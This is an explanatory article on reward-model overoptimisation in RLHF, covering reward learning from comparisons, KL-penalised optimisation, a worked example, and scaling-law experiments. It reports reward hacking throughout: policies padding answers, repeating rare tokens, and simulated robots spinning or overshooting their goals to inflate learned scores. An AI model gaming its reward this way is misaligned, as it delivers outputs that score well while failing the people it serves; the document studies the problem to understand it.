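# Reward-model overoptimisation in RLHF: missing reward directions and the reliability of robustness claims

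## How a reward is learned from comparisons and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The scores only approximate what people want, so training hard enough against them can lead to overoptimisation, where the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

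Length is the best-known example. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists the exploitation of writing style, especially response length, as the most common form of the problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human-labelled comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. Annotators had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the pairs, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, with an average correlation of 0.72 among eight answers to the same question. The language model's answers averaged 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before reinforcement learning and 230 afterwards.

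To see how much of the higher reward came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into 20-token length bins and compared scores within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a run that stayed closer to the original model, 15% remained. The effect of length was also weaker on their other two datasets, where 27% and 53% of the gain remained. To investigate how a 56% lean turned into a 0.72 correlation, they tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. On most pairs it stayed near zero. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length, so the reward model may have learned much of its behaviour from a small number of easy pairs.

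It is harder to say whether the longer answers were worse. Simulated annotators (other language models standing in for people) preferred them to the original model's answers 58% of the time, but a run that rewarded only closeness to a longer target length reached 56%, and the simulated annotators may also favour length. People often like more detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges, and detail makes answers longer. The bias has also changed since 2023. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length bias in all five reward models it tested, but in several of the newer ones the bias was against long answers. The developers of those models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now penalised long correct answers, sometimes scoring them below short wrong ones.

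### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. This model is the reference policy. A policy here is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x; π₀(y|x) denotes the reference policy and π(y|x) the policy in training. The reference policy generates two responses to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Developers collect labels in this form mainly because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

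Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and advised the user to check. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The label alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

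Turning labels into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each response has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

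The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. In practice it minimises the logistic loss, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores y⁺ one point above y⁻ and 1.31 if it scores y⁺ one point below, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

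Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final output layer with one that outputs a single number. The remaining layers act as a feature extractor, turning the prompt x and response y into a vector φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B. The new layer, called the linear head, takes a weighted sum of these entries, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). If the features are held fixed, fitting w is ordinary logistic regression on the differences φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). Most developers train the features along with the head, so the standard theory of logistic regression no longer applies directly.

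Each way responses can differ then corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in this feature space, and the head determines how much a change in that direction raises or lowers the reward. Length is one case where this holds. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems, had a language model pad them from about 170 words to about 480, and averaged the difference in features between the padded and concise versions. Deleting that direction from the features significantly reduced the length bias without making the reward model less accurate on the concise answers.

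The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it cannot determine their absolute level. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless because the best policy also stays the same, but comparisons can leave other reward directions undetermined, and those can cause harm.

### Optimising the score

In the last stage the reward model stays fixed and the language model changes. The standard objective is to maximise

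E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average E runs over prompts and over the responses that π itself produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

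*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. However, a stronger penalty can also make the answers less preferred. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's coefficient on WebGPT, the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated annotators preferred these answers to the standard run's only 45% of the time.

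The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This solution, called the exponential tilt, multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one has a reward one point higher, the optimal policy makes that response 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects real merit or an error in the reward model, so small errors in the reward can cause very large changes in behaviour.

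The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can thus rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Developers cannot compute Z(x) for a real language model because it sums over every possible response, so they approximate the optimum with reinforcement learning, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of high-scoring responses while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

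Best-of-n is a simpler method and needs no further training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The result is still a new policy, and its distance from the old one is easy to work out. Rank all responses by score and let u be the fraction that a given response beats. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u for the largest of n draws is −1/n, which gives

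KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. It grows slowly with n, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The derivation above assumes that no two draws tie. A model with only two equally likely responses can never move more than log 2 (0.69 nats) from its starting point, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws, as with long answers and moderate n.

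Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It turns the exponential tilt around, so that the reward becomes a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The logistic loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. Only the two policies remain in the expression, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without sampling during training. This method still has an implicit reward, which comes from the same limited labels, and DPO and related methods also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, follow the same kind of curve against KL divergence as the scores in conventional RLHF.

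### Proxy reward, true reward and Goodhart's law

The proxy reward is the learned score that optimisation maximises. The true reward is the quality that the score is meant to track, and nobody observes it directly. To plot one against the other, experimenters usually use a larger reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. They train a smaller proxy model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then use the gold model to score the policy optimised against the proxy.

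*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The WebGPT case does not quite meet that definition, because the proxy rose, mostly through length, but no measurement showed true quality falling. Gao and colleagues did measure a fall in gold reward.

Reward hacking is a looser term. Fein and colleagues use it for any case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward, and many authors treat it as a synonym for overoptimisation. It is more useful as a name for the behaviour, such as padding an answer. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the example of repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model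 does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy does not accurately measure the true reward.

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." This is a later rewording of an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made about British monetary policy.

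Researchers disagree about how to address overoptimisation. Some attribute it mainly to the data, because the proxy goes wrong on responses that the comparisons cover badly. They would collect more and better-chosen comparisons, especially of responses that an optimised policy produces. Others would restrain the optimisation with a limit on KL divergence or with pessimism, which means optimising a deliberately low estimate of the reward where there is little data. A third group expects some failures to remain even with both measures, because many different rewards can fit the same comparisons, however many there are. Lambert goes as far as calling overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF.

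Much of this disagreement is about two questions that experiments and proofs can address. The first is whether better coverage of the responses that matter reduces overoptimisation or only postpones it. The second is whether a test on a fixed set of prompts and responses can show that a reward model is robust, when optimisation will move the policy towards responses that the test set may not contain.

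## What comparisons leave undetermined, and how optimisation exploits it

Both questions depend on which parts of the reward the comparisons fail to determine. For a reward model with fixed features and a linear head, there is an exact answer. Let d be the difference in features between the preferred response and the other one, d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). The logistic loss for the pair is −log σ(w·d), and its gradient with respect to the weights w is

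−σ(−w·d) · d

The factor σ(−w·d) is a number between 0 and 1, so it affects how far the weights move along d but can't move them in any other direction. After any number of gradient steps, the total change in w is therefore a weighted sum of the feature differences in the dataset. The set of all such sums is called the span of the differences.

If a direction v is at right angles to every one of these differences, so that v·d = 0 for each compared pair, plain gradient descent doesn't change the head's weight along v. The weight keeps its initial value or, if developers use weight decay (which shrinks all weights a little at every step), drifts towards zero. More labels on the same kind of pair would not affect it. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify only the directions that affect reward differences. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry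 of the gradient separately, which can push w out of the span of the differences, but any resulting movement along v carries no information about what people prefer.

Directions that are missing in this strict sense may be rare. A reward head for LLaMA 7B has 4,096 weights, and the 19,600 comparisons in WebGPT could easily span that space. Directions in which the compared responses hardly differ are a more realistic worry. If a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the typical difference along some feature is 0.02, even an ideal estimate of that feature's weight has a standard error of at least 1. Gradient descent also approaches the estimate about 2,500 times more slowly than it would for a feature with a typical difference of 1, so in a short training run the weight stays near its initial value.

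### A worked example

Suppose the responses to a prompt differ in two features, accuracy a and stated confidence c, which are independent and standard normal under the reference policy. The true reward is a − c², so it rises with accuracy and falls as confidence moves away from its average of 0 in either direction.

The annotators' labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with this true reward, but the two responses in every pair have the same c, perhaps because the developers matched them for tone. The c² terms then cancel, and every feature difference lies along a. With enough labels, the weight on a converges to its correct value of 1, while the weight on c stays at its initial value. If that value is 0.5, the learned reward is a + 0.5c. It ranks new pairs with equal c perfectly, because it orders them by a, as the true reward does.

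The exponential tilt now multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(t(a + 0.5c)), where t = 1/β is the strength of the optimisation. Multiplying a normal density by an exponential of this form moves its mean and leaves its spread alone. The average of a rises from 0 to t and the average of c from 0 to 0.5t, so the average of c² rises from 1 to 1 + 0.25t². This gives

change in true reward = t − 0.25t²

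change in proxy reward = t + 0.5 × 0.5t = 1.25t

KL divergence = (t² + 0.25t²)/2 = 0.625t²

| Strength t | KL (nats) | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | +2.50 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 5.6 | +3.75 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 10.0 | +5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 22.5 | +7.50 | −3.00 |

True reward peaks at t = 2, after 2.5 nats. By t = 4, at 10 nats, the whole gain is gone, even though the proxy has risen steadily. The gain from accuracy grows in proportion to t, while the loss from misplaced confidence grows with t², so the loss eventually overtakes the gain for any nonzero weight on c. This happens later when the weight is smaller. A leftover weight of 0.1 would put the peak at t = 50, more than 1,200 nats away, where it would hardly matter. A weight of −0.5 makes answers underconfident and loses exactly as much true reward as a weight of 0.5.

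### Why a prompt-only shift is harmless

Adding to the reward a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change the best policy. The term multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when we divide by the normalising constant Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove this.

The arbitrary baseline f(x) does matter in one practical case, when developers train several reward models and take the median or minimum of their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes no sense if each model has its own f(x), because the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest baseline. To fix the baseline, they added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

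In the worked example, the term 0.5c takes the same value for both responses in every pair, so in the training data it is indistinguishable from a shift that depends only on the prompt. But the policy can produce other responses to the same prompt with a different c, and the tilt weights those differently. At t = 4, if two responses are equally accurate and equally likely under the reference policy, but one is a standard deviation more confident, the optimised policy is 7.4 times as likely to produce the more confident one.

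*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) develops a general theory of what data leave undetermined about a reward. A reward is partially identifiable if even unlimited data could not distinguish it from some other rewards. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. The data are sufficient for training a policy if all the rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same policy.

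By this standard, comparisons do well in principle. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of every pair of complete trajectories (sequences of states and actions from a starting point) determine the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which complete trajectory is better. The other is any change to the reward of steps that no trajectory can reach. Neither affects the best policy as long as the environment stays the same. Noise in people's choices helps, because the share of annotators who prefer one response indicates how large the difference in reward is, whereas noiseless choices would reveal only the order. This depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators are unlikely to fit any such model perfectly.

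The theorem therefore implies that the failure in the worked example comes from the choice of pairs. Even unlimited comparisons between responses with equal c determine the reward only up to an arbitrary function of x and c. The true reward a − c² and the learned reward a + 0.5c differ by c² + 0.5c, which is such a function, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish them. The two rewards nonetheless have very different optimal policies.

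### What fills the gap

Skalse and colleagues also consider a reward learned in one environment and used in another where different states are reachable. They conclude that the result will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. In a reward model, much of that bias comes from the pretrained language model it is built on.

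In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, starting some from Meta's Llama 3.2 and others from Google's Gemma 2. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma-based models, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher and words about love and relationships lower. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over about the first third of training and then levelled off. In further runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

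Adding more comparisons narrowed the gap, which would not have happened if the comparisons contained no information about these values. The values therefore probably lie along directions that the comparisons determine only weakly, where the starting point's influence fades slowly. The method also mainly tests one-word answers, and it is unclear how much the same bias affects the scores of ordinary long answers.

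Eisenstein and colleagues varied even less. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. The 25 had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data. For summarisation at the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

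That figure alone isn't very strong evidence, since the top candidates may have been almost equally good. The stronger evidence is that a reward model's top-ranked candidate scored markedly worse under models from other pretraining seeds than under models from its own, and this gap persisted as size increased. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. One would expect this from the span argument. Rewards of a + 0.5c and a − 0.3c agree on every pair with equal c, and they disagree only when the policy can vary c.

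A reward direction can be missing because the model's features do not represent it, because the compared responses never differ in it, or because they differ in it only when they also differ in something else. More labels of the same kind help with none of these problems, and better-chosen pairs help only if the features represent the direction.

### Features the model lacks

If two responses have the same feature vector φ(x, y), every linear head gives them the same score, even if annotators prefer one to the other. In the worked example, the head's only inputs are a and c, so it cannot represent c².

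In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a reward model lacks information that the preferences depend on. In one task, a simulated robot had to feed a person with a spoon. When the reward model had information about the food, the policy trained on its reward succeeded 97% of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so the policy itself did not need it.

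A reward model can also effectively lack a feature even when its inputs contain everything needed to compute it. In another of their tasks, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm, which meant moving the point of contact by a minimum distance without pressing too hard. The inputs included all the relevant positions and forces, but the reward model failed to learn what counts as scratching, even with more data or a larger network. Adding a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched greatly improved performance.

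### Features that never vary within a pair

In the equal-c comparisons, the model represents confidence and could learn a weight for it, but no pair provides evidence about what that weight should be. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem in robots that learn a linear reward from people. In one of its examples, a person demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot then asks the person to choose between two ways of moving. If both keep the same distance from people, the answer gives the robot no information about how much that distance matters.

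Merker and colleagues therefore had the robot select pairs that differ in the neglected features and tell the person to focus on those features when answering. The usual method starts from beliefs based on the demonstrations, including false beliefs about the neglected features, and uses its early questions to correct the false ones. Discarding the beliefs about the neglected features before asking any questions improved results by up to 30.8% in simulation when the robot could ask only a few questions. The false starting beliefs play the same role as the leftover weight of 0.5 on c.

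A related effect occurs in language models trained directly on comparisons, with DPO or similar methods. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that the final hidden state, the vector from which a model computes next-token probabilities, drifted during training by nearly the same vector for preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends on the difference between the two responses, so it did little to limit this shared offset. In four runs that later broke down, the offset lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

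In these methods, the score comes from the policy's own probabilities, which must add up to one, so the offset cannot be a harmless prompt-only shift that lowers the score of every possible response equally. When both compared responses become less likely, other responses become more likely. In one run with Llama 2, 89% of the lost probability went to a single rare token, and almost every sampled answer ended up repeating it. The same model still ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 held-out lists. To check that the offset was the cause, Li and colleagues added it to the hidden states of the original model, which then collapsed in the same way. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect.

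The collapse is an extreme case. It occurred in 14 of 17 base models, but under a loss that keeps widening the gap between responses, to about 42 nats per token. Standard DPO largely stops widening the gap at about 0.3 nats. It did not cause collapse even with three times the usual training, although a smaller offset still appeared. The finding also comes from policies, and a separate reward model might behave differently.

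The offset's growth suggests a limit to the span argument, in which features are fixed and the weight on a feature that doesn't vary stays the same. The offset presumably grew because all the responses share the same network, so a change that separates two responses can also move both of them. Developers who train the features along with the head can't assume that an undetermined direction will stay where it began.

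### Features that vary only together

Suppose now that the compared responses do differ in confidence, but the more accurate one is always more confident too, and the gap in confidence is half the gap in accuracy. Suppose also that one response's confidence is as far above average as the other's is below, so that c² is the same for both and the labels depend only on accuracy. Every feature difference then points along (1, 0.5), so the comparisons determine only one combination of the weights, w_a + 0.5w_c = 1. A reward of a fits perfectly, and so does a reward of 2c, which ignores accuracy.

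Starting from zero weights, gradient descent converges to 0.8a + 0.4c, the only solution within the span. This is the earlier reward a + 0.5c multiplied by 0.8, so true reward again peaks at 2.5 nats and returns to zero at 10. The false weight here comes from the data, so a clean initialisation does not prevent it. Neither does weight decay, which shrinks both weights in proportion.

The main experiments by Tien and colleagues show how this can happen even with plentiful and varied data. For each robot task, they took an expert policy and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, to produce behaviour ranging from good to bad. They used the simulator's true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of the 324 recorded trajectories. They then trained a small neural network on these labels as a reward model, and used reinforcement learning to optimise a policy against it for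 a million steps. In Reacher, the simplest task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful policy than for the successful one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher). Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and the reward itself was at fault. The 60% for feeding is well below the 97% for the same task in the experiment on missing information, so the results evidently vary considerably with the set-up.

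The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its speed of rotation plays no part in the true reward, but in the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher speeds. The reward model therefore learned a small positive weight on speed, which hardly affected its accuracy on the test pairs. By spinning, the arm reached speeds far outside the training data, where even a small weight produced a large predicted reward. Speed and true reward did not always vary together in the data, but a weak correlation was enough once the policy could push speed much further than the data did.

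In the feeding task, the true reward rises as the spoon approaches the mouth and falls beyond it. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the spoon's position along a line through the head change together. The reward model learned to favour positions further along that line, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the worked example, the true reward also rises and then falls as confidence increases. Among slightly underconfident answers, with c around −0.25, it rises with c at a slope of 0.5. Comparisons among those answers alone would produce the false weight of 0.5.

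Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved Reacher but did not help with feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input. Increasing the training data from 780 to 52,326 pairs of the same kind raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher. A larger reward network matched the true reward more closely on the training states but less closely on the states the policy visited. In the experiments with noisy labels, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%, so higher accuracy on fixed data does not guarantee a better policy.

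They also ran preliminary tests of the two standard remedies. In one, they spent 50 rounds sampling ten trajectories from the current policy, labelling them against each other and against the old ones, and continuing training, but the policy remained poor. In the other, they penalised the policy for moving away from the training states, using a separately trained classifier to estimate the distance. Reinforcement learning exploited errors in the classifier too, and the results got worse. The KL penalty in RLHF does not have this weakness, because developers can compute it from the probabilities of the two policies.

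It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The networks were small, the labels came from a simulator, and the failure did not occur in every task. In a fifth task, where a simulated animal had to run and the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, training on the two larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward.

### Two repairs to the worked example

One repair is to make the weight on c zero, by initialising it there or by using enough weight decay. With comparisons at equal c, the learned reward is then a. If a and c are independent, this works because the tilt raises accuracy by t without changing confidence, so true reward keeps rising.

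But suppose that more accurate answers also tend to be more confident under the reference policy, with a correlation of 0.5, so that selecting for accuracy also selects for confidence. When the average of a rises by t, the average of c rises by 0.5t, and the change in true reward is t − 0.25t², as before. The KL divergence is slightly smaller, at 0.5t², so true reward peaks after 2 nats instead of 2.5 and returns to its starting value after 8 instead of 10. This is the simplest case of a proxy that omits something people value. A weight of −0.5 on c would avoid the loss by cancelling the correlation and keeping average confidence constant, but pairs with equal c can't reveal that this weight is needed.

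The other repair is to vary c within the pairs. Suppose annotators compare responses drawn at random from the reference policy, with a and c independent again. High and low confidence are then equally common and lower the true reward equally, so by symmetry the best-fitting weight on c is zero, and with enough comparisons the false weight of 0.5 disappears. The weight on a comes out somewhat below 1, because differences in c² also affect the labels, and these act as noise when the fitted reward is linear. Optimising this reward now raises the true reward in proportion to t. This is a real improvement, of the kind that coverage coefficients are meant to measure.

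Even so, no linear function of a and c can express the penalty on c². The policy still produces overconfident and underconfident answers as often as the reference policy did, so the penalty averages one point. Optimising the true reward at t = 2 would reduce that average to 0.2. To match this, the reward model would need c² as a third feature, and annotators would need to compare answers that differ in c², which answers with c = 1 and c = −1 do not.

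## The measured decline in true reward, and which forms of Goodhart's law explain it

The worked example assumes that the true reward must eventually fall. In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful attempt to measure such a fall in language models. Human judgements would have been expensive because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements, so they used a gold reward model instead.

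### The 2022 experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to write 100,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two smaller proxies because their accuracy was close to chance.

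They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

One sample of N answers is enough to evaluate best-of-n for every n up to N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the method, which ranks the answers by proxy score and considers every possible subset of n answers. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of these subsets, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Multiplying each answer's gold score by its fraction and adding the results gives the expected gold score for best-of-n.

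One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of n = 10 answers was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the best answer was a sentence about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, but the averages over many prompts changed smoothly, with the gold score rising to a peak and then falling while the proxy score kept rising.

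### The two curves

Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The square root makes sense if rewards are roughly normal. Tilting a standard normal reward by exp(t·r) raises its mean by t and gives a KL divergence of t²/2 nats, so the gain is √2·d. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence, even if the proxy is perfect.

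In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, or how much gold reward each unit of d adds while optimisation is still light. β determines how quickly those returns diminish. The peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β, and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β, after four times as many nats as the peak. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

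The worked example follows the best-of-n formula exactly, even though it uses the exponential tilt. Its KL divergence is 0.625t², so t is 1.26d, and the change in true reward, t − 0.25t², becomes 1.26d − 0.4d². With α = 1.26 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 2.5 nats and falls to zero at 10 nats, as before.

In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at a distance of one nat, where log d is zero. Gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 7.4 times as many nats. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimisation. Gao and colleagues tried versions with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

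Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, at about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data already seen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some theoretical support for a single peak by giving conditions under which true reward can change direction at most once as n grows. The proxy scores were harder to model. They grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit well.

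Neither formula can be used to compare methods at the same number of nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Changes to a policy that affect neither reward can also add to the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

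### What changes the curve

Larger reward models did better. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so only β differed. Changes in β can move the peak a long way, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. If that ratio rises from 2 to 3, the peak is 2.7 times as far out in d and 7.4 times as far out in nats.

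More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Beyond that point, gold scores rose steadily and overoptimisation decreased, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

To check whether the small datasets gave too few training steps, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,000 comparisons for four passes. The test loss was 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass, and the gold score did not improve. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655, so the new comparisons mattered more than the extra steps. Even this reward model was weak, since guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

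They found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data (Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026). They also tested whether two reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and training data. The results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. If equal test loss generally meant equal robustness, we could learn a good deal about a reward model's robustness by testing it on fixed data.

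In this experiment, the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. The experiment compared only these two sizes.

The result for the KL penalty is the most surprising and probably the least secure. Most of the runs had no penalty, though PPO's own limit on each update still restrained the policy somewhat. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but the same gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping early would also have done. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given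 divergence. Gao and colleagues said in an online discussion of their paper that the result was sensitive to training settings and that they were less confident in it than in their others.

They used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose developers split a run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

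R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd·log k, offsets part of the decline. With four stages (k = 4), it adds 1.39βd. The formula can't hold for very large k, because it predicts that reward grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula experimentally.

### The gold model is not a human

The experiment measures how far optimisation against a proxy departs from the gold model's preferences, which can differ from what people want. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the answer about potholes above the correct answer, a sponge. Annotators also make mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues suggested that this gap between labels and human intent, which their experiment does not measure, may be the larger part of the problem.

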